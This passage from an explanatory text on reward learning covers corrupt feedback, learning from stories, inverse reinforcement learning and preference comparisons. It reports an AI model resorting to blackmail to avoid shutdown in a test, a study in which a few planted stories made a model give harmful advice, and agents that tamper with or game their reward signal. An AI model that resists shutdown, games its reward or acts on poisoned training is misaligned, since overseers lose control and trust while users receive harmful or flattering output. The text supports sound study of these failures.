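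A **reward signal** gives each risky state one vantage point, and 1 is greater than 2q only when q is 0.

Everitt and colleagues consider **learning from human actions** in the form of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent watches a person who knows the true reward. If she turns from the hall into the kitchen rather than the shower, the agent can infer that the kitchen leads to something at least as good. This is information about other states, so the feedback is decoupled. But the agent learns only about places that she could soon reach. If three rooms may be corrupt, each risky room needs seven vantage points, and few rooms have that many neighbours. Everitt and colleagues call this source a borderline case and construct an example in which a misperceived human action misleads the agent.

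**Stories** can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere, so every state that someone can describe can realistically have more than 2q vantage points.

In one form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a supervisor occasionally gives a **careful evaluation** of a given situation. The robot could return to the laboratory, where engineers have checked its sensors, and ask there about the shower. It needs only one safe state from which to ask, however many other states are corrupt.

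Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations are the safest of the four, but only for *sensory corruption*, meaning faults in how the agent receives information. A supervisor who misjudges the shower will also misjudge it in the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors need different assumptions.

### Stories as a source of values

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed learning from stories. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) presented their system, Quixote, as a substitute for the missing "user manual" for being human. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) collected stories from online workers, converted them automatically into a reward function, and used it to train an agent in Robbery World, a simulation of a bank robbery. An agent can receive a story about a bank without being near one,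 which is the property the theorem requires.

A fault in one place does little harm here. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state where it hears only stories about its own greatness, and a majority vote over other states would correct these. A slant that runs through the whole collection is more serious, because hearing more stories with the same slant does not correct it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) gives a possible example. Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to stay online in a test scenario, and the company thinks the model most likely learned such behaviour from science fiction, much of which depicts badly behaved AI.

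Anthropic found that training on new fictional stories with a different slant, about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour even in tests that looked nothing like the stories. But its researchers could recognise the slant in the original collection because they already knew how they wanted the model to behave, and a majority vote over that collection would not have revealed it.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) measured how few bad stories are enough to change a model. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.9 per cent after training on harmless stories alone. It never did so when the user stayed polite.

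The 100 bad stories outweighed the other 5,900 because they were the only ones in which anyone insults the adviser. Theorem 19 relies on a separate vote for each state, and all the votes on how to treat a rude person were corrupt. A large collection of honest stories therefore protects a learner only in the situations those stories describe.

Another result in the same paper fits a majority vote less well, because the model picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters reacted to a certain phrase by talking about bees, and dismissive ones by talking about crows, the model mostly adopted the habit of talking about bees. A majority vote would give both kinds of character equal weight. The experiments do not test the theorem, because this kind of training teaches a model to produce certain text and does not estimate a reward function. But they suggest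 that giving a language model many stories is a poor substitute for the vote the theorem requires.

### Whether any place is safe

Careful evaluations avoid the counting problem but need a safe state. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) starts from the opposite premise, that an agent can influence any feedback mechanism. REALab is a simulated 3D world with no separate channel for rewards. Each reward is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

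If the agent moves the block that the system repositions at each update, the error lasts only until the next update, but moving the reference block makes every later reading wrong. Such lasting damage undermines the idea of a safe state, because an agent can do it elsewhere and the effects can persist when it enters the laboratory. An agent can also cause lasting changes in people. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games, since a user with simple tastes is easier to satisfy. If that user later evaluated the assistant in a secure room, her answers would be recorded correctly, but they would reflect the tastes that the assistant had given her.

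Careful design can sometimes protect feedback from corruption. In many robotics experiments, for example, the robot has no physical access to the machines that calculate its reward. Safe states are therefore more plausible for a robot arm that sorts parts than for an assistant that talks to its evaluator all day.

### Where cross-checking fails

The no-free-lunch theorem applies again if corruption can be the same everywhere. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without a limit on corruption, an agent cannot tell a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. Consistent corruption can occur when a fault travels with the agent. In a grid world from a 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like small pictures taped to its camera lens that stay in view wherever it goes. If a robot read all its reports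 through such a lens, they would agree perfectly despite being corrupt.

Reports from different places can also share a source. In the five-room example, the same owner answers the radio every time. If she wrongly believes that the shower is good for the robot, it will hear this in all five rooms. Counting these reports as five votes is a mistake because they all contain one person's opinion. In the terms of the theorem, her error makes every room corrupt, so q is 5. Moving the robot around does not guard against this error, so the designer needs feedback from people who could be wrong independently of each other.

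The designer also has to know q. Disagreement between reports shows that some states are corrupt, but the agent can't conclude from agreement that few are. Suppose the reports from four rooms give the shower a reward of 0 and the report from a fifth gives it 1. The robot can trust the four only if it knows that at most one room is corrupt. If four rooms could be corrupt, the lone report might be the true one. The agent cannot learn q for itself because, as the 2019 paper notes, it never observes the true reward.

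Some recent theory still relies on such a limit, as with the cap on flipped labels in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) does not. In its setting, a learner watches someone choose among options and tries to work out what that person values, without knowing how many rounds are bad, meaning that the person did not choose the best option. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to the number of bad rounds. That is tolerable for occasional mistakes, but a broken shower sensor gives a false reading on every visit, so the number of bad rounds would have no limit.

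The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, that the number of states is finite, and that the corruption in a given state never changes. Everitt and colleagues list relaxing these assumptions as open problems. An agent that tampers with its data breaks the third.

#### Learners that misuse a check

Even a perfect check helps only if the learner draws the right conclusion from it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this with language models. In a simple game, one of two buttons pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds, the reports may reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started to lie. The reports alone cannot show which. Nik Khah then added one independent record of what a round had really paid. That record is enough to tell the two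 cases apart, because a scorekeeper who starts lying in this game lies in every later round.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, identified every lying scorekeeper. But it also classified an honest scorekeeper as a liar 38 per cent of the time when nothing in the game had changed and the record matched the report. Its accuracy with honest scorekeepers depended heavily on which round the record covered, although the round should not matter. When the Qwen models correctly identified a liar, they still accepted what the liar said about a new pair of buttons more than 80 per cent of the time in a separate question.

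These models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning in writing, so current models may do much better. The two kinds of mistake would harm a household robot differently. If the robot wrongly judges a reliable source to be faulty, it discards the kitchen reports that could have corrected the error about the shower. If it identifies the fault but doesn't act on it, it still ends up in the shower.

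### Rich data and decoupled data

Every report in Theorem 19 is a single number, the simplest possible format for feedback. A robot in the kitchen that receives "shower: 0" can still use it to question the reading of 1, because the number describes a room that the robot is not in.

Feedback in a richer format is not necessarily easier to cross-check. Suppose the owner demonstrates that the shower is worthless by stepping in and walking straight out. The robot films her from inside the shower, where steam fogs its camera, and the video seems to show her staying there contentedly. The video contains far more information than a reward number. But if the robot can see her demonstrations about the shower only through that camera, the video is no easier to check than the original reward reading, because nothing the robot receives elsewhere can contradict the mistake.

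A designer needs to know whether feedback received in one place would contradict a broken sensor in another. The format of the feedback affects this indirectly. Stories and comparisons usually specify which situations they are about, whereas a number from a remote control needs a label, or the learner will apply it to the present situation. Feedback can also be decoupled to different degrees. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that feedback may concern a random distant state or only a different action in the current one. Decoupled approval uses the latter form.

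### Making corruption unprofitable

Theorem 19 is about finding the true reward despite corruption. In their 2018 draft, Everitt and Hutter make the broader claim that data that are both rich and decoupled can discourage an agent from corrupting its data at all. If the reward model has learned from feedback received elsewhere that switching off the cameras or tampering with the reports is bad, every step toward corruption lowers the agent's reward. Everitt and Hutter call this a local optimum without corruption. The agent may know that a much higher reward exists elsewhere, but it would have to accept a loss to reach it. A plain reward signal almost never creates such a barrier, because the reward can rise as soon as the agent corrupts the signal.

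They suggest three ways for a reward model to maintain the barrier. It can learn that certain situations are bad before the agent enters them. It can withhold a high reward from a situation that looks good until data from a trusted situation confirm it. It can also compare data from many situations, so that one successful deception is not enough to breach the barrier.

The barrier may not hold against a persistent agent. Suppose a reward model estimates the shower's value by averaging all reports about it, starting with four reports of 0 from the other rooms, and each visit to the shower adds a report of 1. The first visit raises the estimate only to 0.2, below the kitchen's 0.8. After 17 visits the estimate is 17/21, or about 0.81, and the shower is rated the best room in the house. An agent that plans far enough ahead could accept the early losses. If the model allowed only one vote per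 room, repeated visits would not help the agent, because the shower would still have one vote against four. But the agent could defeat that rule too if it learned to forge reports from the kitchen.

Everitt and Hutter expect many practical reward models to be vulnerable to this kind of persistence. Making the model learn more slowly would delay the takeover, but also the owner's corrections. They conclude that decoupled data may not be enough on its own. They also leave open how rich the data must be to keep an agent from corrupting it, and how to measure that richness.

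## Learning from demonstrations

No other reading contradicts the faulty shower sensor, because the robot receives readings of the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. However, the owner knows the shower's true reward, and the robot can watch where she goes. What it learns from watching her depends on what it assumes about how her actions relate to what she wants.

### Inferring a reward from a walk to the kitchen

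A robot can use demonstrations in two ways. *Behaviour cloning* copies the actions, so the robot learns to walk from the shower to the kitchen because its owner does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from the actions, and the robot then makes its own plans to pursue it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes IRL as generalising better. If someone locks the usual door, a robot that has inferred that reaching the kitchen is rewarding can look for another way in, which a robot that only copied the walk cannot do.

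Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000: given behaviour that is optimal for some unknown reward function, find the reward function. Real people are not optimal, so many later methods assume that a person usually picks good options and sometimes slips. The *Boltzmann choice model* makes this exact. It gives the probability that a person in state s takes action a as

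P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and making the best choices afterwards, and the sum runs over every action b the person could have taken. The number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action.

Suppose the owner is in the shower and can stay or walk to any other room. Every room is one step from every other, so her prospects after this step are the same whatever she does. They cancel out of the formula, which leaves only the reward of the room she picks. Let the robot consider two hypotheses. Either the shower is wonderful and worth 1, or its sensor is broken and it is worth 0. The other rooms have the rewards that the robot has read there, from 0.8 in the kitchen down to 0.2 in the bedroom. With β = 5, the model predicts:

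| What the owner does | If the shower is wonderful | If the sensor is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the shower | 63.6% | 1.2% |
| Walks to the kitchen | 23.4% | 63.6% |
| Walks to the hall | 8.6% | 23.4% |
| Walks to the study | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| Walks to the bedroom | 1.2% | 3.2% |

She walks to the kitchen, which is about 2.7 times as likely if the sensor is broken as if the shower is wonderful. A robot that started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the wonderful shower now puts them at 3.3 to 1, whereas a million readings taken in the shower would have left them unchanged. After three such walks, the robot gives the broken sensor a probability of 69 per cent. Its plans change after the first walk, because the shower's expected true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.77, below the kitchen's 0.8.

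The walk is evidence about the shower because the owner could have stayed there, which is why demonstrations count as partly decoupled. But the walk provides little information. If the study and the bedroom swapped rewards, a walk to the kitchen would be as likely as before, so the robot can't learn from it which of the two is better. Adding 10 to the reward of every room would not change the table, so the robot can learn that the kitchen is better than the shower, but not whether either is good.

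### Rewards that explain everything

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour, because every policy is optimal when no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions, a cap on the size of rewards and a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. These rules select one reward function, but they express the designer's preferences and provide no evidence about the demonstrator.

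The Boltzmann model does better here. Under this model, the owner would choose each of the five options 20 per cent of the time if every room were worth zero, so her repeated walks to the kitchen are evidence against that.

Some ambiguity survives even unlimited data. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.9, and a rival reward function adds a payment of 900 for entering the shower, a charge of 100 for every step spent there, and a charge of 1,000 for leaving. Discounted at 0.9, the payment and the charges cancel exactly, however long she stays. Her behaviour would be the same with or without them. Researchers call such an addition *potential shaping*, and its general form is

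R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state. In the example, Φ is 1,000 in the shower and 0 elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that potential shaping doesn't change the ranking of all policies. A robot that can't tell a reward R from a shaped version R′ will therefore still behave correctly, as long as it acts in the same environment as the person and uses the same discount factor. They find no such guarantee if either changes.

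### Separating what people want from how they err

The Boltzmann model assumes a particular way that the owner makes mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure, including any biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner knows the person's policy π perfectly, and any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π could explain it.

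Several explanations fit the owner who leaves the shower for the kitchen:

- She prefers the kitchen and chooses well.
- She prefers the shower and always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, in every state, and her planner takes whatever pays immediately.

Any reward function is consistent with the demonstrator's behavior, because she could be following a planner that ignores the reward. Watching her for longer does not help, since the learner already knows her whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards, treating her policy as the corrupted signal, so the same bound on regret also holds for demonstrations.

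A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this fails too:

1. Applying p to R gives π, and the instruction to do so is short. No candidate can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few extra lines turn π into the planner that ignores rewards, or into the reward for doing exactly what π does. These empty explanations are about as simple as a candidate can be.
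3. Take the sensible explanation and reverse both parts, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The behaviour is the same, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program.

The third step is the most damaging, because it means simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it must contain a great deal of detail about human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to account for such differences.

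People do infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as a plausible desire or a reasonable mistake, which they could not have got from observation alone. A robot's designer has to supply some of these too. Even asking the owner which room she likes requires an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour and the robot must assume that she means it, but in most households that is a modest assumption. The theorem rules out learning values with no assumptions, but doesn't establish how few are enough.

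### Learning the link from examples

One way to supply the missing assumption is to train the learner on cases where the reward is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on many tasks. For each task, the network receives recordings of behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true rewards, and it learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour. The researchers don't have to specify how the demonstrators err.

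They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 10,000 labelled situations per task. Some demonstrations were systematically wrong. In the "hard" set, the arm circled around a position that was not the goal. In another set, the arm was supposed to demonstrate picking up an object and placing it, but only reached toward the goal, as a person might point. The researchers then trained agents on the inferred rewards and scored them from 0 for getting no closer to the goal to 1 for reaching it:

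| Task and demonstrations | Agent trained on inferred reward | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, hard | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Pick and place, hard | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Pick and place, gestures only | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Standard imitation methods scored zero or below in all three cases. The new method handled consistent errors better than heavy noise. If a demonstrator always misses in the same way, the network can learn to correct for it, whereas random movements destroy information about the goal.

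This approach needs a lot of labelled data. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled situations for each, the pick-and-place score on hard demonstrations fell to 0.02. The demonstrator must also make the same kinds of errors after training as during it. If the household robot learned from recordings made with a clean camera, steam on the lens would cause a new kind of error that the network had never learned to undo. All the labels in these experiments came from a simulator with access to the true reward, which a designer usually lacks.

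### Demonstrations as teaching

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the robot's owner acts as if nobody were watching her. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that this approach has two faults. First, a robot that adopts her reward function as its own would learn from watching her make coffee in the morning to want coffee itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

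*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) replaces this set-up with a two-player game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is an explicit goal.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and, if it had no idea beforehand how strongly, would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands this as a sign that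 she values the two kinds almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

A robot that doesn't understand a hint in a demonstration will take it for a plain preference, and so misread accurate data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect this, since people who want to teach will not behave like experts working alone.

### Two explanations for the same button

A CIRL agent treats everything it sees as evidence about what the person wants and does not value reward for its own sake. Everitt and colleagues (2017) report an informal dispute among safety researchers over whether this makes the agent immune to corruption. Some argued that it does, because an agent gains nothing by falsifying its own evidence. Others replied that the agent is as vulnerable as one that sees reward numbers, because it sees only actions that depend on the reward.

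Everitt and colleagues answer with an example that has two states, which can stand for the kitchen and the shower. The robot can go to either room, or it can wait and let its owner decide by pressing a button marked "kitchen" or "shower". The buttons are unreliable, and the robot does not know how unreliable. Whenever it waits in the shower, it sees her press "shower", and half the time it ends up in the kitchen anyway. Two hypotheses explain this:

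| | She prefers the kitchen | She prefers the shower |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's view in the shower | Corrupt | Correct |
| Button she really presses | Kitchen | Shower |
| Button the robot sees | Shower | Shower |
| Effect of the button she presses | Moves the robot to the kitchen half the time | Keeps the robot in the shower half the time |

Both hypotheses predict the same observations with the same probabilities, so waiting longer doesn't change the odds between them. If the robot initially thought a correct view was more likely than a corrupt one, it concludes that she prefers the shower, goes there and stays. If she actually prefers the kitchen, its regret is maximal.

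In this example, the owner's buttons have no effect in the kitchen, so her choices there reveal nothing, and all the evidence comes from the corrupt state. If the buttons did have an effect in the kitchen, and the designers had made sure that the robot saw her presses there correctly, the robot would have had a safe source of evidence and could have learned the truth.

The example shows that CIRL is not immune to corruption, since an agent can reason correctly from false evidence and still end up in the shower. It does not show that CIRL is as fragile as ordinary reward learning, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that CIRL may be less fragile. The false explanation works only because both hypotheses happen to predict the same rate of movement between the rooms, whereas a reward sensor stuck at 1 can mislead an agent without any such coincidence. If one hypothesis predicted a rate of 80 per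 cent and the other 50, the robot could tell them apart by counting movements.

False demonstrations can also do more damage than their number suggests. In the earlier table, staying in the shower is about 55 times as likely if the shower is wonderful. A single false recording of the owner staying there would cancel four genuine walks to the kitchen, whether it came from a bad camera or from someone who planted it. A designer can reduce the effect by making the robot trust demonstrations less. For example, if the robot assumes that one demonstration in ten shows a random choice, the false recording cancels about three walks instead of four. This doesn't stop someone who can plant recordings freely, because they can plant more to make up the difference.

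### What a wrong model of the person costs

A robot can learn the wrong reward even from accurate recordings if it has the wrong model of how its owner chooses. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for a small reward nearby because she never considers a large one further off. The Boltzmann learner assumes that she weighed both, and infers that the small reward must be nearly as good.

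Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic result on how wrong the learner's model of the demonstrator can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. The pessimistic result holds for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations. They construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose true reward is very far from the one it infers. Her behaviour differs from the model only in windows around the recorded actions. These windows are so narrow that the overall difference is negligible, but they contain all the data the learner has. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

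Their optimistic result assumes, roughly, that as the reward parameters change, an action's probability rises to a single peak and falls away on either side. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c measures how sharp the peak is. Halving the model's error halves the bound. They tested this in a game in which players land a spacecraft and the learner has to infer the position of the landing pad. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot toward an imitation of these players, the error in the inferred position shrank.

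Skalse and Abate (2022) show that a learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no deviation from it. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model still finds the best policies if the person's errors follow some other pattern, as long as she takes the best action most often and every other action occasionally. It also finds them if its value of β is wrong. These guarantees assume unlimited data, and they fail if the learner has the wrong discount factor.

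*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that small errors in the assumptions used to infer a reward from demonstrations can make that reward badly wrong. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard model of the demonstrator can guarantee an error below 0.5, at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The same is true if the assumptions about how actions change the world are wrong.

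The payments and charges for using the shower help explain this. They cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89 the later charges weigh slightly less, which leaves an extra 10 for every step in the shower, while no real room is worth more than 1. A learner that assumes 0.9 cannot rule these payments out, and if the correct factor is 0.89, they make the robot return straight to the shower.

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who prove that a slightly wrong discount factor causes only a slight error. The results differ because they allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments the learner had to find a single number, such as the position of the pad, so a reward of 900 for entering the shower could not arise. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, and object that real data rarely single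 one out. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but rank two options in opposite order.

The optimistic result is more relevant when the designer knows which few details of the task are uncertain, such as the position of a landing pad. It gives little reason to expect success in learning a person's values in general. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the limited set must still contain the true reward.

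### Signs that the inference has gone wrong

Skalse and Abate advise designers to examine a learned reward carefully before using it. A quick test is to infer the reward again with a slightly different discount factor. If changing the factor from 0.9 to 0.89 reverses the ranking of the kitchen and the shower, that ranking came from the assumed discount factor rather than from the owner.

Another warning is behaviour that is very improbable under the fitted model. With β = 5 and a broken sensor, the model predicts that the owner will walk to the kitchen about 64 per cent of the time. The probability that she does so 20 times out of 20 is then about 1 in 8,000. If she does, she may be more reliable than the robot assumed. But the front door may be in the kitchen, in which case the 20 walks are not separate judgements about the shower, and the robot has become far too confident.

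Repeated failures can also mislead a reward learner. Players who keep crashing short of the landing pad are probably not trying to crash there, so a learner that assigns high reward to the crash site is probably mistaking their lack of skill for their goal.

It also helps to check where the evidence for a high reward comes from. In the button example, all the evidence for the shower's high reward came from the shower itself. Schwarzer and colleagues found a related failure where there was no evidence. When their labelled situations did not cover everywhere an agent might go, the network sometimes inferred high rewards that the agent could exploit without doing the task. If an agent scores far above the demonstrators by doing something none of them did, it may have found such a place.

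A close fit to the demonstrations is only weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct, because an owner who prefers the shower but always chooses badly would produce exactly the same recordings as one who prefers the kitchen and chooses well.

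## Learning from preference comparisons

People can't demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot, but they can watch two attempts and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour to make. Developers later adapted the method to train chatbots.

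### The 2017 procedure

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the rewards that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. She picks the better one, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

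People took three to five seconds to answer each comparison, and they judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In one game the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

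Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. They also tested both formats without human error, by training the reward model on either perfect comparisons or each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, where rewards are hard to predict because they vary widely in size. In the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

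### From choices to rewards

The reward model has to turn choices into numbers. It does this with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))).

This is the Boltzmann choice model with only two options, and β again sets how reliable the person is. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β R(A)) gives

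P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B)))),

so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

The owner compares two one-step clips, one of the robot in the kitchen, worth 0.8, and one of it in the shower, worth 0. With β = 5, she picks the kitchen with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98. She picks the kitchen over the hall, worth 0.6, only about 73 per cent of the time. The learner infers reward gaps from these frequencies, so a choice she makes 98 per cent of the time implies a gap of about 0.8.

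Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since people occasionally answer even easy questions carelessly. This lowers the predicted 98 per cent to about 93 per cent and keeps one odd answer from having too much influence.

### What developers changed for language models

For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this method and several successors. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), developers adjust the language model to fit the comparisons, without training a separate reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, developers use a model to judge answers by a written set of principles, which replaces much of the human labelling.

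Many developers now also use *rubrics*, lists of criteria against which an AI judge scores each answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI and describes rubric-based tests in law, finance, science and writing. A rubric score is a scalar reward signal, so this part of the field has moved from comparisons back to numbers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

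score = true reward + bias + noise.

Averaging reduces the noise. Whether comparisons remove the bias depends on whether both options share it.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose the owner is in a generous mood and adds 0.3 to everything. The kitchen now seems worth 1.1 and the shower 0.3, but the difference is still 0.8, so she still picks the kitchen 98 per cent of the time. But if she gave ratings instead, and rated the hall on a generous day and the kitchen on an ordinary one, the hall would get 0.9 and the kitchen 0.8, and the robot would learn the wrong order.

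An error that affects only one option doesn't cancel out. Suppose the owner judges from the robot's own log, in which the shower reads 1. The difference is now 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the probability that she picks the kitchen falls to 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27. Collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model's estimate of this wrong difference more precise. If the fault had turned both readings into 1, she would pick each room half the time, and the model would learn that they are equally good.

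Chatbots have a similar problem with *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. The reward model learns to score flattery higher when only one of the two answers flatters the user, since equal flattery in both doesn't affect the comparison.

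*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) strengthens sycophancy. Roughly, a model becomes more sycophantic if, among its answers before RLHF, the reward model scores the agreeable ones higher on average than the others. Randomly flipped labels and careless raters are a separate problem, which training methods address in other ways.

### Withholding reward until a person confirms it

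A reward number from a sensor arrives while the agent is still in the situation being scored. With comparisons, the owner judges clips of past events and can do so somewhere else. This makes it practical to withhold a high reward until trusted data confirm it, as Everitt and Hutter suggest.

Suppose the designer trains three reward models on different samples of the owner's comparisons. None of the samples includes a shower, and the models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for it. If the robot plans with the lowest prediction, the kitchen still scores higher. Meanwhile, the program shows the owner a clip of the robot in the shower and one of it in the kitchen, and she picks the one she prefers. The shower's value stays low if she picks the kitchen, but if she picks the shower, all three predictions rise and the robot can go back. This caution makes the robot slow to take advantage of places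 that really are good.

Christiano and colleagues used part of this arrangement. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. But the agent's reward was the average of the models' predictions, so behaviour that nobody had confirmed could still earn a high reward.

The person also has to keep judging new behaviour as the agent changes. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

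This protection comes from judging the clips later and elsewhere, so it doesn't require comparisons. Rating the same clips from 1 to 10 afterwards could also provide it, though the owner's ratings would still vary with her mood.

### When a shared constant changes the goal

The cancellation of shared offsets can hide what the task is, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its charging station. A three-step route totals −3 and a ten-step route −10, so the robot should take the shortest route. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the totals become 3 and 10, so the robot does best by never arriving.

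Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these two reward functions, no matter how many are collected. A two-step clip has a total reward of −2 under one function and 2 under the other, whichever way the robot is moving, so any two such clips tie under both functions.

The constant is harmless if every run lasts the same number of steps. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for another reason: ending a run when the robot falls over reveals that falling matters. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem with constants may also be part of the reason researchers commonly fix the length of runs.

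They trace the problem to the assumption that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Most people would prefer a clip of the robot approaching its charger to one of it moving away, although each costs two points. Knox and colleagues therefore model people as preferring the clip with less *regret*, here meaning how far the clip falls short of the best decisions. When actions have predictable results,

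regret(clip) = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the best return available from a state onwards. If the robot starts three steps from the charger and moves two steps closer, its regret is −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. If it moves two steps away, its regret is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. The model now predicts a clear preference for approaching the charger. It would predict no such preference if each step earned a point, because a robot one step from the charger could still turn back. The owner's choices can therefore tell the two reward functions apart.

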